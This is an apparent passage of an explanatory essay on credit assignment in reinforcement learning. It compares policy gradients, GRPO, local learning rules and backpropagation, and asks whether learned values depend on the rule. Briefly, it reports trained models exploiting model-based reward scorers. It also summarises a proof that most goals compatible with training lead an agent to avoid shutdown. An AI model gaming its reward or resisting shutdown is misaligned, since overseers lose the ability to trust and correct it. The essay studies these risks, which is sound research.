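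GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops the critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token of the correct answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token of the wrong ones gets –0.58. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question, as *A Brief Overview* (2026) points out.

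The details of GRPO also affect credit. The original formula divides each answer's update by its length, so each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty of a token in a 100-token one. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Small groups add a bias because each answer counts towards the mean it is compared with. *SocialRL* (2026) proves that this bias is inversely proportional to group size.

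DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind GRPO, still used it for its V4 models of 2026. It trained separate experts with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged them by on-policy distillation, in which the final model writes its own answers and learns to match the experts' probabilities for each token. According to the technical report *DeepSeek V4*, the distillation stage used more than ten experts and replaced an earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning. Credit in this stage comes from the experts' token probabilities, and reward affects the final model only through its effect on the experts.

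### One score for a whole episode

Suppose a child first either sings or stays quiet, which has no effect, and then either reaches for the juice or doesn't. Each choice starts at 50%. Reaching earns a reward of 1, and the baseline is the average reward, 0.5. For each choice, the derivative of the log probability with respect to the action's score is +0.5 if the child takes the action and –0.5 otherwise. Multiplying by the advantage gives the changes, with a learning rate of 1:

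| Episode | Estimated advantage | Change in score for singing | Change in score for reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sings, reaches | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Stays quiet, reaches | +0.5 | –0.25 | +0.25 |
| Sings, doesn't reach | –0.5 | –0.25 | +0.25 |
| Stays quiet, doesn't reach | –0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

In the first episode, the update reinforces singing exactly as much as reaching. The error comes from the advantage, which is the same for both actions although only one of them contributed to the reward. Backpropagation correctly identifies which weights made singing more likely.

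Averaging removes the error because the four kinds of episode are equally common and their changes for singing cancel. With a fixed policy, the typical error in the average is $0.25/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ episodes. After 100 episodes, this is a tenth of the real effect of reaching, and after 10,000 it is a hundredth.

A real learner may not get that many informative episodes. Once the child always reaches, every episode earns 1, so the baseline rises to 1 and the advantage falls to 0. If chance has raised the score for singing by then, it stays up. Averaging also depends on the child sometimes singing without reaching and sometimes reaching without singing.

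Language models face this problem on a much larger scale. Zhang's (2026) survey of credit assignment methods, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports that DeepSeek-R1's answers to hard competition problems average about 23,000 tokens. In one set-up for software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes a wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, dozens of correct later actions get the same penalty as the mistake. If it recovers and succeeds, the wrong call gets the same reward as every other action. Zhang calls equal credit for every token a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes.

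### Narrowing credit in time

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so leaving those rewards out of the action's credit is an improvement with no drawback. It doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does for language models.

A critic can help in that case by letting the learner credit each action with the TD error, which is the change in predicted return from one step to the next plus any reward received. If the critic correctly predicts 0.5 both before and after the child sings, singing gets 0 and reaching gets $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so a single episode is enough to credit the right action.

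But suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.7 after singing, perhaps because singing happened to come before juice a few times. Singing now earns a credit of 0.2 whether or not the child goes on to reach, and more episodes don't remove the error until the critic itself improves. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regard such bias as worse than noise, because even unlimited data may not prevent a poor result. They proposed a compromise that PPO commonly uses:

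$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

Here $\delta$ is the TD error and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, each action is credited with only its own TD error, so singing gets the false 0.2. At $\lambda = 1$, singing is credited with the full later return minus the critic's first prediction. This credit is +0.5 when the child goes on to reach and –0.5 otherwise, which is noisy but correct on average. Values of $\lambda$ in between give a mix of the false credit and the noise.

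The discount factor $\gamma$ also narrows credit, by shrinking the effect of distant rewards. Schulman and colleagues show that discounting in effect ignores consequences much more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away. They also show that, when the real aim is total undiscounted reward, it biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) gives typical values of 0.95 to 0.995, which correspond to horizons of roughly 20 to 200 steps. If rain comes 500 steps after the decision to take an umbrella, a discount factor of 0.99 leaves less than 1% of the credit for that decision. A learner trained this way tends towards nearsighted actions. GRPO with a single final score has no such bias, because it gives the first token as much credit as the last.

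Trainers can also score each step of the reasoning. In the version *DeepSeekMath* describes, a separate model does the scoring, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. This can separate a good step from a bad one within the same answer, but it also changes the reward, because the learner is now rewarded for whatever the scoring model rates highly. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on how research projects develop, reports that DeepSeek tried step scoring early in its work on R1 and abandoned it. Steps were hard to define and to judge, and the team expected the model being trained to exploit the scorer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adds that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training goes on.

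Schulman and colleagues cite a 1999 result that adding rewards of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ doesn't change which policy is best, where $\Phi$ is any score for states and the learner moves from $s$ to $s'$. If singing leads to a state with a score of 0.2, the child gains 0.2 on entering it and, with no discount, loses 0.2 on leaving. Scores from a judge of reasoning steps don't generally cancel like this, so an experiment that compares step scoring with a single final score usually changes the reward as well as the way credit is assigned.

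A more direct way to measure a step's credit is to return to the moment before it, try an alternative and compare the average results. Zhang shows that you can't always tell from a text log alone whether a step helped or hurt. Suppose an agent searches a website when the site is working, relies on memory when it isn't, and always succeeds. If the log doesn't record whether the site was working, it contains no evidence about how the agent would have done with the other choice.

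### Reward can change perception too

In the small network, the missing juice changed the connections from the cup and the voice as well as those to the output. The same happens in a large network that maps images to actions. Reward can change any adjustable weight on the path, including those that detect edges, colours and objects, as long as the weight carried some activity and affected the chosen action.

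Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian. The input had a separate unit for each person and no information about what people had in common. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network had hidden units that represented a person's nationality, generation and branch of the family, and it answered the other four correctly. That network learned from correct answers, but a policy gradient sends its signal back through the layers in the same way. So reward can help to build the concepts that it later credits, if those concepts improve the reward. If the cup and the voice always come together, reward creates no pressure to represent them separately.

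A programmer can prevent this with a stop-gradient, an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant during the backward pass. Actor-critic programs routinely apply one to the advantage. Otherwise the network could raise its objective by lowering the critic's predictions, which would increase the advantage even if the reward stayed the same. *DeepSeek V4* describes a similar step in earlier distillation methods, which treated the gap between the expert's and the student's log probabilities as a fixed advantage for each token.

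If the programmer puts the stop-gradient between the hidden units and the output of the juice network, the last two weights in the table change as before and the other four stay at 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. Reward can then assign credit only to the patterns that A and B already represent, much as the striatum can credit only what the cortex sends it. The update is no longer the full gradient of the error, because it leaves out the gradient for the first four weights.

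## Do local learning rules and backpropagation learn different things?

A synapse in the brain has no obvious way to carry out a backward pass. To assign credit to the connection from the cup to A, backpropagation needed the weight from A to the output, which isn't available at a synapse on A. For networks that act over time, the usual method is backpropagation through time (BPTT), which also stores the activity of every past moment and works backwards through that record. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey of learning rules, notes that biological systems do not appear to keep such a record. Brains presumably use rules that need less information, and these might assign credit to different things. But a rule that uses only local activity and a broadcast reward can still, on average, push the weights in the same direction as backpropagation.

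### A local rule that follows the gradient

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for networks of units that fire at random. Take a single unit that decides whether the child reaches for the juice. It fires ($a = 1$) with probability $p$ and otherwise stays silent ($a = 0$). An S-shaped function of its weighted inputs determines $p$. After the reward $r$ arrives, the weight on an input $x$ changes by

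$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(r - b)(a - p)\,x$$

where $b$ is the baseline, as before. The connection needs to know only its own input, whether the unit fired and how likely it was to fire. The remaining factor, $r - b$, is one number that goes to every unit alike, as dopamine might.

Let $R_1$ be the average reward when the unit fires and $R_0$ the average when it stays silent. Leaving out the learning rate, the average change is

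$$p(R_1 - b)(1-p)x + (1-p)(R_0 - b)(-p)x = p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)\,x$$

The expected reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_0$. The slope of the S-shaped function is $p(1-p)$, so a small increase in $w$ changes $p$ at a rate of $p(1-p)x$, and the expected reward at a rate of $p(1-p)(R_1 - R_0)x$. The average change in $w$ is the same expression, because the baseline cancels out, so it follows the gradient of expected reward.

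For example, let $p = 0.6$, $x = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and let the reward be 1 for reaching and 0 for not reaching. If the unit fires, the weight changes by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If it stays silent, the weight changes by $-0.5 \times -0.6 = 0.3$. The average change is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.24$, which equals $p(1-p)$. With a baseline of 0, the two changes would be 0.4 and 0, and the average would still be 0.24.

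The result also holds for a unit deep inside a network. $R_1$ and $R_0$ are then averages over the other units' activity, and the unit's weights can affect the reward only through its own firing. Williams extended the proof to episodes with a single reward at the end, where each connection keeps a running total of $(a-p)x$ and multiplies it by $r - b$ when the reward comes.

### Why the noise grows with the network

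The local rule does not use information about how the units connect to one another. Each unit in effect correlates its own random variations with the reward while all the other units are varying too.

Suppose there are $N$ units, each fires half the time, and each firing adds $c$ to the reward. If $b$ is the average reward, a unit's own contribution changes its weight by $c/4$ on every trial. Each of the other $N-1$ units adds $+c/4$ if it did the same as this one and $-c/4$ if it did the opposite. These additions average to zero over many trials, but on any one trial their typical total is $\sqrt{N-1} \times c/4$. With 101 units, this noise is therefore ten times the signal. With 10,001 units it is a hundred times the signal, and the learner has to average about 10,000 trials to make the two equal.

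Backpropagation avoids most of this noise because it calculates each unit's effect from the network's weights. Williams reported that the purely local method was generally very slow even when it succeeded. He also showed how to combine the two methods, so that only the output units act at random and backpropagation carries their credit back through the rest of the network. Modern policy gradient methods do the same, so their noise comes from the choice of actions rather than from every hidden unit.

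### An idle thought before the juice

Suppose that half the time, a tune runs through the child's head just before the juice arrives. The tune has no connection to the cells that control reaching. The child also reaches half the time, reaching earns a reward of 1, the baseline is 0.5, and the learning rate is 1. The table gives the change in the connections that bring the tune to mind under three learning rules. The coincidence rule, $\Delta w = r\,a\,x$, strengthens whatever was active when the reward came.

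| Trial | Backpropagation | Williams's rule | Coincidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune, reaches | 0 | +0.25 | +1 |
| No tune, reaches | 0 | –0.25 | 0 |
| Tune, doesn't reach | 0 | –0.25 | 0 |
| No tune, doesn't reach | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |

Backpropagation multiplies the credit by the tune's effect on reaching, which is zero, so the tune gets no credit on any trial. Williams's rule gives the tune credit on some trials and takes that credit away on others, as the policy gradient did with the child's singing. The coincidence rule makes the tune more and more common, even though the tune never helped.

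The simple three-factor rule for dopamine lies in between. It uses a prediction error instead of the coincidence rule's raw reward, so the two trials with the tune give changes of +0.5 and –0.5, which cancel only if the baseline is right. If the child is improving quickly and the baseline lags at 0.2, the changes are +0.8 and –0.2, and the average over all four trials is +0.15. A brain with this rule could strengthen thoughts that merely accompanied pleasant surprises early in learning.

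Williams's rule doesn't have this problem, because $a - p$ averages zero whatever the baseline is. But it requires each cell to compare its firing with how likely it was to fire. Williams describes a variant that replaces $p$ with a running average of the unit's recent firing, which a cell could more plausibly track. In tests on tasks whose inputs don't change, the variant generally learned faster and more reliably than the original.

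A thought that has no effect on the action may soon gain one, though. Suppose the tune is connected to the reaching cells with a weight of zero. When the tune is active, it is one of the inputs $x$ to the reaching unit, so that weight changes by $(r-b)(a-p)x$. If $p$ is 0.5, the change is +0.25 whether or not the child reaches. From then on the tune makes reaching more likely, and backpropagation starts to credit the connections that bring it to mind. So although backpropagation gives no credit to a thought that cannot affect the rewarded action, it can give influence to one that just happened to be present.

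### Noise, bias and the reach of the signal

Local rules could differ from backpropagation in how noisy their updates are, whether the average update is biased, and which circuits the reward signal reaches. Each would affect values differently.

Noise can have lasting effects, but it doesn't favour any particular kind of correlate. In one simple version of Williams's rule, the unit adjusts its firing probability directly, by $\alpha r(a - p)$. The unit always settles on one choice eventually, and there is some chance that it settles on the worse one, even though its average movement is towards the better one. For an idle tune, neither option is better, so its probability stays the same on average. If that probability starts at 0.5, the tune is equally likely to end up constant or to disappear. Noise would therefore give different children different superstitions.

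A systematic bias would push every learner in the same direction. For instance, a decaying eligibility trace favours whatever came last before the reward. A rule that multiplied each action's credit by the immediate reward instead of the whole later return would go further wrong. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that such a rule generally produces a worse policy. The exception is a task in which each choice is rewarded immediately and doesn't affect later choices. Behavioural experiments often use such tasks, which can't reveal this bias.

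More training may correct a bias that reduces the learner's reward, but not a bias towards a cue that always comes with the juice. Systematic bias is therefore the most plausible way for a local rule to change which values the learner acquires.

Which circuits the reward signal reaches could matter even more, since reward cannot train a circuit that its signal never reaches. The brain-like AGI account relies on separate training signals for separate circuits. But this separation has little to do with whether the learning rule is local, because a programmer can produce it under backpropagation with a stop-gradient.

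### Sending errors back through the wrong weights

Some local rules are designed to approximate the backward pass. In feedback alignment, which Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues proposed in 2016, errors travel back to the hidden units through separate connections with fixed random weights, so updating a connection doesn't require access to the weights in later layers.

In the small juice network, backpropagation sent a signal of –0.4 to A and –0.1 to B, because their output weights were 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose the random feedback weights are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The signals are then –0.1 and –0.4, so most of the credit goes to the unit with less influence. The network still learns, because the extra credit makes B more active than A, which makes B's output weight grow faster. B gradually gains more of the influence that the feedback weights attribute to it.

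How much the cup matters here depends much more on the initial weights than on the learning rule. Before training, the cup alone produces a prediction of 0.34 and the voice alone produces 0.16. Suppose both networks see the cup and the voice together and learn in small steps until they predict the full 1. The cup alone then produces about 0.59 in the network trained by backpropagation and 0.58 in the one trained by feedback alignment. Reversing the feedback weights changed the result by only 0.01, whereas exchanging the initial weights of the cup and the voice would make the voice the stronger cue under backpropagation. The learning rule might have a larger effect in other networks.

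### Changing activity before changing weights

Predictive coding departs further from backpropagation. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network changes its activity to reduce the prediction errors. It changes its weights only after the activity has settled. Each weight change depends on the activity at one end of the connection and the error at the other, so the rule is local.

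Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, call this principle prospective configuration. They illustrate it with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should now expect the sound less, but still expect the smell as much as before.

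Their simulation uses one input for the sight of the river, one hidden unit, and two outputs for the sound and the smell. All the weights start at 1, so both predictions are 1. The correct answers are now 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. With linear units and a learning rate of 0.2, backpropagation lowers the weight from the river to the hidden unit to 0.8, and the weight from the hidden unit to the sound to 0.8. The next time the bear sees the river, it predicts 0.64 for the sound, but its prediction for the smell has also fallen, to 0.8, even though the smell was still there.

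In the predictive coding network, the hidden activity $h$ first settles at the value that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(h-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0-h)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-h)^2$$

which is $h = 2/3$. At this value the hidden unit predicts too much sound and too little smell. The weight to the sound therefore falls to about 0.91, while the weight to the smell rises to about 1.04. The weight from the river to the hidden unit falls to 0.93. The next predictions are about 0.85 for the sound and 0.97 for the smell. The sound has changed less than under backpropagation, but the bear has kept nearly all of its expectation of salmon.

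The two kinds of network make the same predictions if they have the same weights, so Song and colleagues could compare the learning rules fairly. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each rule. Prospective configuration learned faster when the network updated after every example, forgot less when it alternated between two tasks, and did better when training data were limited. It also earned more reward on three standard control problems, Acrobot, MountainCar and CartPole, though the team ran each only three times.

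Their comparisons with human behaviour are more relevant to which things a learner comes to associate with each other. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while something pushed it off course, one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without pushes, some participants felt the "blue" push on a red background. This changed how they compensated the next time they saw blue, even though blue had been absent during that trial. The predictive coding network did the same, because the push partly reactivated the hidden unit for the blue context, and the connections from that unit then changed. In a backpropagation network with the same structure, those connections did not change because the unit was inactive.

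In another experiment, people chose between two options, one of which was more likely to pay off. After an unrewarded choice, brain activity that tracks expected reward fell if they chose the same option again but rose if they switched. Failure with one option had apparently raised their estimate of the other. Prospective configuration reproduced this pattern too, but backpropagation did not. Song and colleagues also cite conditioning studies in which animals used feedback to learn about absent stimuli, and report that their model can reproduce an example.

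In these simulations, two learners with the same experience and network structure form different associations because their learning rules differ. A child who infers from the juice that it's snack time might grow fonder of other things that go with snack time, even if they weren't on the table. But the human and animal data don't establish that brains use the local rule. Earlier researchers explained the same results by supposing that people infer a hidden context, and a network trained by backpropagation could learn to make that inference if its inputs included recent feedback.

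The boundary between local learning rules and backpropagation isn't sharp. Song and colleagues note that a predictive coding network makes the same updates as backpropagation if its activity moves only a few steps before the weights change. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) describes a cortical model with an adjustable setting for how strongly errors influence activity. When the influence is weak, the model learns in a way similar to backpropagation, and when it is strong, the cells learn towards a target pattern of activity.

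### Equal training scores, different results on new examples

Two learners can also do equally well in training and differ afterwards. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compared BPTT with three biologically plausible rules while keeping the data, objective and architecture the same. Two were three-factor rules, e-prop and one with random feedback weights, and the third added local signals between cells. All three leave out some of the indirect ways a connection can affect later activity. The networks learned to recognise handwritten digits presented in pieces, to produce a pattern over time, and to judge whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched.

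Training accuracy was mostly similar for all the rules. On new examples, accuracy fell more for networks trained by the biologically plausible rules than for those trained by BPTT, and the size of the drop varied more from run to run.

Liu and colleagues trace this to the shape of the solutions. Training can end in a wide valley, where small changes to the weights barely affect the error, or in a narrow one, where they raise it sharply. Networks in narrow valleys tend to do worse on new examples, though the correlation is loose. A learner that takes large steps along the gradient tends to jump out of narrow valleys, while one that takes small steps can settle in them. The team measured how far each approximate update moves along the true gradient, as a fraction $\rho$ of the full gradient step, and found values between about 0.02 and 0.3. For a simplified case, they proved an upper limit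 on the curvature of the valley where a learner can settle, which is $1/\eta$ for BPTT with learning rate $\eta$ and $1/(|\rho|\eta)$ for an approximate rule. With equal learning rates, the approximate rules could therefore settle in valleys about 3 to 50 times as sharply curved as BPTT could.

As a test, they multiplied BPTT's updates by $\rho$, so that it moved along the gradient at the same pace as the three-factor rule. BPTT then settled in similarly narrow valleys and did worse on new examples. The difference therefore seems to come mainly from the size of the useful step, not from which connections received the credit. Raising a local rule's learning rate doesn't solve the problem, because it also magnifies the part of the update that points away from the gradient, which makes training unstable.

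The question about values is similar because it also concerns what a learner does in situations that training did not cover. But the networks in this study learned from correct answers, and the new examples were of the same kind as the old ones. The experiment shows that the learning rule can affect how reliably a network generalizes, but none of its tests separated two things that had always occurred together in training.

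Another open question is whether the rules lead to different activity inside the network. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge*, a modelling paper from 2023, mentions theoretical work in which some biologically plausible rules learned in qualitatively different ways. Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, compared networks trained by e-prop and by BPTT with recordings from brains. At equal accuracy, the two kinds of network resembled the recordings about equally well. Liu and colleagues report that the architecture and the initial conditions could matter more than the learning rule. This fits the feedback alignment example, in which the initial weights determined which cue was stronger. But networks with similar overall activity could still differ in how strongly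 a particular cue influences behaviour.

### Agents without errors between layers

*Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals* (Guan, Verch and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison on reward-based tasks. Its algorithm, Artificial Dopamine, imitates how dopamine reaches many neighbouring synapses at about the same strength. Each layer of the network predicts the return from each action, computes its own TD error and changes only its own weights. No errors pass between layers, though upper layers send their activity down to lower ones at the next time step. The agent acts on the average of the layers' predictions.

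The team compared it on fourteen tasks with three established methods that use backpropagation. These were DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and SAC and TD-MPC2, two strong methods for controlling simulated robots.

| Tasks | Compared with | Artificial Dopamine's result |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | DQN | About equal |
| Asterix, Freeway | DQN | Slightly better |
| Seaquest, Space Invaders | DQN | Worse |
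| Five simulated-robot tasks | SAC, TD-MPC2 | Close or equal, but slightly slower to learn |
| Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Lunar Lander, Acrobot | DQN | Better on average |

In Cart Pole, for example, the new agent reached the maximum score of 500 more consistently than DQN. Artificial Dopamine also classified 98.7% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 57.3% of the colour photographs in CIFAR-10, a harder image test.

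These results suggest that a reward learner can learn moderately difficult tasks without error signals between layers. The algorithm is still not a purely local rule, because it uses gradient descent within each layer and learns from replayed batches of 512 samples. It also relies heavily on the connections that carry activity downwards, without which performance collapsed on Seaquest and Asterix.

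In Seaquest, the agent controls a submarine that has to surface regularly, carrying a rescued diver, to renew its oxygen. It can earn more in the short term by staying down and attacking enemies. In some runs, the Artificial Dopamine agent became what Guan and colleagues call "ultraconservative" with oxygen. It survived an average of more than 1,500 steps per episode for several thousand episodes, then changed strategy. The DQN agents consistently averaged fewer than 800 steps. Both kinds of agent were trained on the same reward, and Guan and colleagues take the difference in behaviour as a sign that their algorithm could learn completely different policies from DQN's.

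Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a difference in acquired dispositions, but it is weak evidence that the learning rule changes values. The two agents also differed in architecture, and the cautious strategy didn't last. The agent that surfaced often may also have done so only to earn points. Like most of the other studies, this one measured performance, and a learner that cares about oxygen could get the same score as one that cares about points.

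An experimenter could tell the two apart by training the same architecture with each learning rule, switching off learning, and then changing the game so that oxygen never runs out. If one agent kept returning to the surface, even by unfamiliar routes, though it lost points by doing so, that would be much better evidence of a value.

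## Does only the reward matter if training goes on long enough?

The differences between learning rules described so far may disappear if training goes on long enough. If the child keeps coming across empty cups, any rule that raises reward should eventually stop the child reaching for them, however much credit the cup received early on. Noise, the starting state and the order of events would then affect only how long learning takes, and the reward alone would determine the final result, as has been proved for certain learners.

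### The Q-learning theorem

Q-learning keeps a table with one number, $Q(s,a)$, for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action and choosing the best actions afterwards. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$, it changes that one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

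Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that every entry in the table of action values converges to its true value with probability 1. Their proof covers a world with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, where what happens next depends only on the current state, the action and chance.

The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often. Watkins and Dayan concede that this is a strong condition, but add that no method could be guaranteed to find the best policy under a weaker one.

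The step sizes $\alpha$ for each entry must add up to infinity, while their squares add up to a finite number. The sequence 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meets both conditions. The steps 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast, so the initial guess keeps half its influence forever. A constant step of 0.1 doesn't shrink at all, so the entry never settles if the reward varies by chance.

Finally, the values must be in a table, so that changing one entry leaves the others alone.

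The proof shows why the initial table stops mattering. It treats the agent's experience as a deck of cards. Each step is recorded on a card, with the newest on top, and the bottom card holds the initial table. In a game played with this deck, a player who takes action $a$ in state $s$ searches down from the top for cards that record that action in that state, and at each one tosses a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$. The player keeps searching until the coin lands heads, then collects the reward on that card, moves to the state that followed, and continues with the cards below. A player who reaches the bottom card collects the initial value, and the game ends.

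Q-learning's current table holds exactly the best values for this game. As the deck grows, the game resembles the real world more closely, and the chance of reaching the bottom card within any fixed number of moves falls to zero.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that there is only one table to converge to because the average update shrinks the difference between any two tables. If two tables differ by at most 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, one full update leaves them at most 9 apart, and a second leaves them at most 8.1 apart.

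Policy gradients have similar guarantees. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that if a policy has a separate score for each action in each state, and the gradients are exact, its return approaches the best possible at a rate of $1/t$, so ten times as many updates leave roughly a tenth of the shortfall. The proof assumes that training has some chance of starting in every state. According to *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025), such policies still reach the best return when the updates weight states incorrectly. So in this setting even a biased rule can produce the best behaviour, which is a strong argument for the view that only the reward matters.

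But the table removes much of the problem that learning rules have to solve. In a table, "cup and voice together" is one state and "cup alone on a shelf" is another, and juice in one has no direct effect on the entry for the other. The learner never has to divide credit between the cup and the voice. Watkins and Dayan note that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table, and a language model couldn't use one, because a 100-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{500}$ possible versions. A network instead uses the same weights for many situations, so the learning rule determines which of those weights change.

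### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees optimal behaviour, not a particular motive. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the motives that remain possible the training-compatible goal set. They define a goal as a reward function that the agent has learned, which may differ from the one that trained it. A goal belongs to the set if, in every state the agent visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action according to that goal.

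For a child who has only ever had juice from the red cup, the goals consistent with training could include getting juice, reaching the red cup and getting whatever the brain registers as reward. They also include goals that match at the table but differ everywhere else, since training doesn't restrict how good an unvisited state is.

These disagreements can have large consequences. Suppose a trained agent enters a new part of the world, where it can either shut down or carry on. Under one compatible goal, shutting down is worth 5, once, and being in a certain room is worth 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the room is worth $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ in total, so the agent shuts down. If the two numbers are swapped, staying in the room is worth 50 and shutting down is worth 0.2, so it carries on. Both goals fit the training equally well, because the agent visited neither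 place during training.

Krakovna and Kramar prove that if there are $n$ such rooms, at least $n$ out of every $n+1$ compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, that the discount factor is high enough, and that the agent can't get back from the new state to any state it saw in training.

They turn this count into a prediction by assuming that the agent learns a goal and that training selects it at random from the set. They list both assumptions as simplifications for later work to examine. The second is doubtful if learning rules have consistent biases, because a rule biased towards conspicuous cues would produce similar goals every time.

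### Two cues and three learning rules

A small calculation shows which differences more training can remove. Suppose a bright light of strength 3 and a faint sound of strength 1 always come together, followed by a reward of 1. The learner multiplies each cue's strength by a weight to get that cue's prediction, and both weights start at zero.

Gradient descent adds the two predictions and changes each weight in proportion to the error and the cue's strength. The light's weight therefore grows three times as fast as the sound's. Learning stops when the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, because $3 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.1 = 1$. The light supplies 0.9 of the prediction and the sound 0.1.

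Another rule also adds the predictions, but uses the error only to choose which direction to move the weights, and moves both by equal steps. (Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, does almost exactly this on its first update.) The weights stop at 0.25 each, so the light supplies 0.75 and the sound 0.25.

A rule with separate errors compares the reward with what each cue predicts by itself. Each cue gains weight until it predicts the full reward, so the weights end at 1/3 and 1. When both cues are present, this learner averages their predictions.

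All three learners now correctly predict a reward of 1 when the cues come together. No error remains, so more trials of the same kind would change nothing.

Now we add trials with the light alone, which bring the reward, and trials with the sound alone, which don't. All three kinds of trial are equally common.

| Learning rule | Light alone, after joint trials only | Sound alone, after joint trials only | Light alone, after mixed trials | Sound alone, after mixed trials |
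|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal steps | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate errors | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For gradient descent and the equal-steps rule, only one pair of predictions fits all the trials: 1 for the light and 0 for the sound. Both rules reach this pair, provided that the equal steps shrink over time. They disagreed earlier only because training never separated the cues.

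With separate errors, the sound's value settles at 0.5, because half of all the trials with a sound bring a reward. That average is accurate, but the rule cannot attribute the reward on joint trials to the light. If approaching a cue takes effort worth 0.2, this learner will keep approaching the sound when it comes alone, expecting 0.5, and will lose 0.2 every time. More training of this kind won't help, but adding a unit that responds only to the sound without the light would. A table in effect has such a unit for every combination of cues.

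Animals probably don't learn by separate errors alone, because under that rule a familiar light wouldn't block learning about a new sound.

To the extent that predictions guide what a learner approaches, varied experience makes some learning rules converge but not others. If experience stays narrow, even the difference between 0.9 and 0.75 can last indefinitely.

### Turner's reply about exploration

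Turner replies to the convergence argument that real agents never try everything. He imagines an extremely rewarding drug that is available only on the other side of the world. An algorithm that meets the theorems' conditions carries the drug's high value back from state to state until the agent travels across the world to take it. But people can avoid such drugs, and an agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself. Turner concludes that the theorems don't apply to real agents, "even in spirit".

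Even in theory, the drug isn't quite as inescapable as he suggests, because its value to the agent depends on the discount factor, $\gamma$. Suppose staying at home brings a reward of 1 at every step, which is worth 10 in total when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The drug brings 100 once, with nothing before or after. If the drug is ten steps away, it is worth $100 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 35, so the best policy is to go, but if it is thirty steps away, it is worth about 4 and the best policy is to stay.

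The main point about exploration holds up well, though. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (2026) considers agents that keep choosing some of their actions at random. Even this is enough only if the world has no traps, which are groups of states where the agent could get stuck forever without the episode ending. If there is a trap, such as death for an animal, the agent may visit everything outside it only a limited number of times.

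The same limit applies to policy gradients. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the gradient for a policy with a separate score $\theta_{s,a}$ for each action in each state:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; d(s)\;\pi(a|s)\;A(s,a)$$

Here $V$ is the expected return and $d(s)$ measures how much of its time the agent spends in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The other factors are the probability of the action and its advantage. If the agent never reaches the drug, $d(s)$ is zero there and the score doesn't change, however large the advantage. A very small probability has much the same effect. An agent that takes an action once in a billion steps, and lives for a million steps, will probably never find out what the action does.

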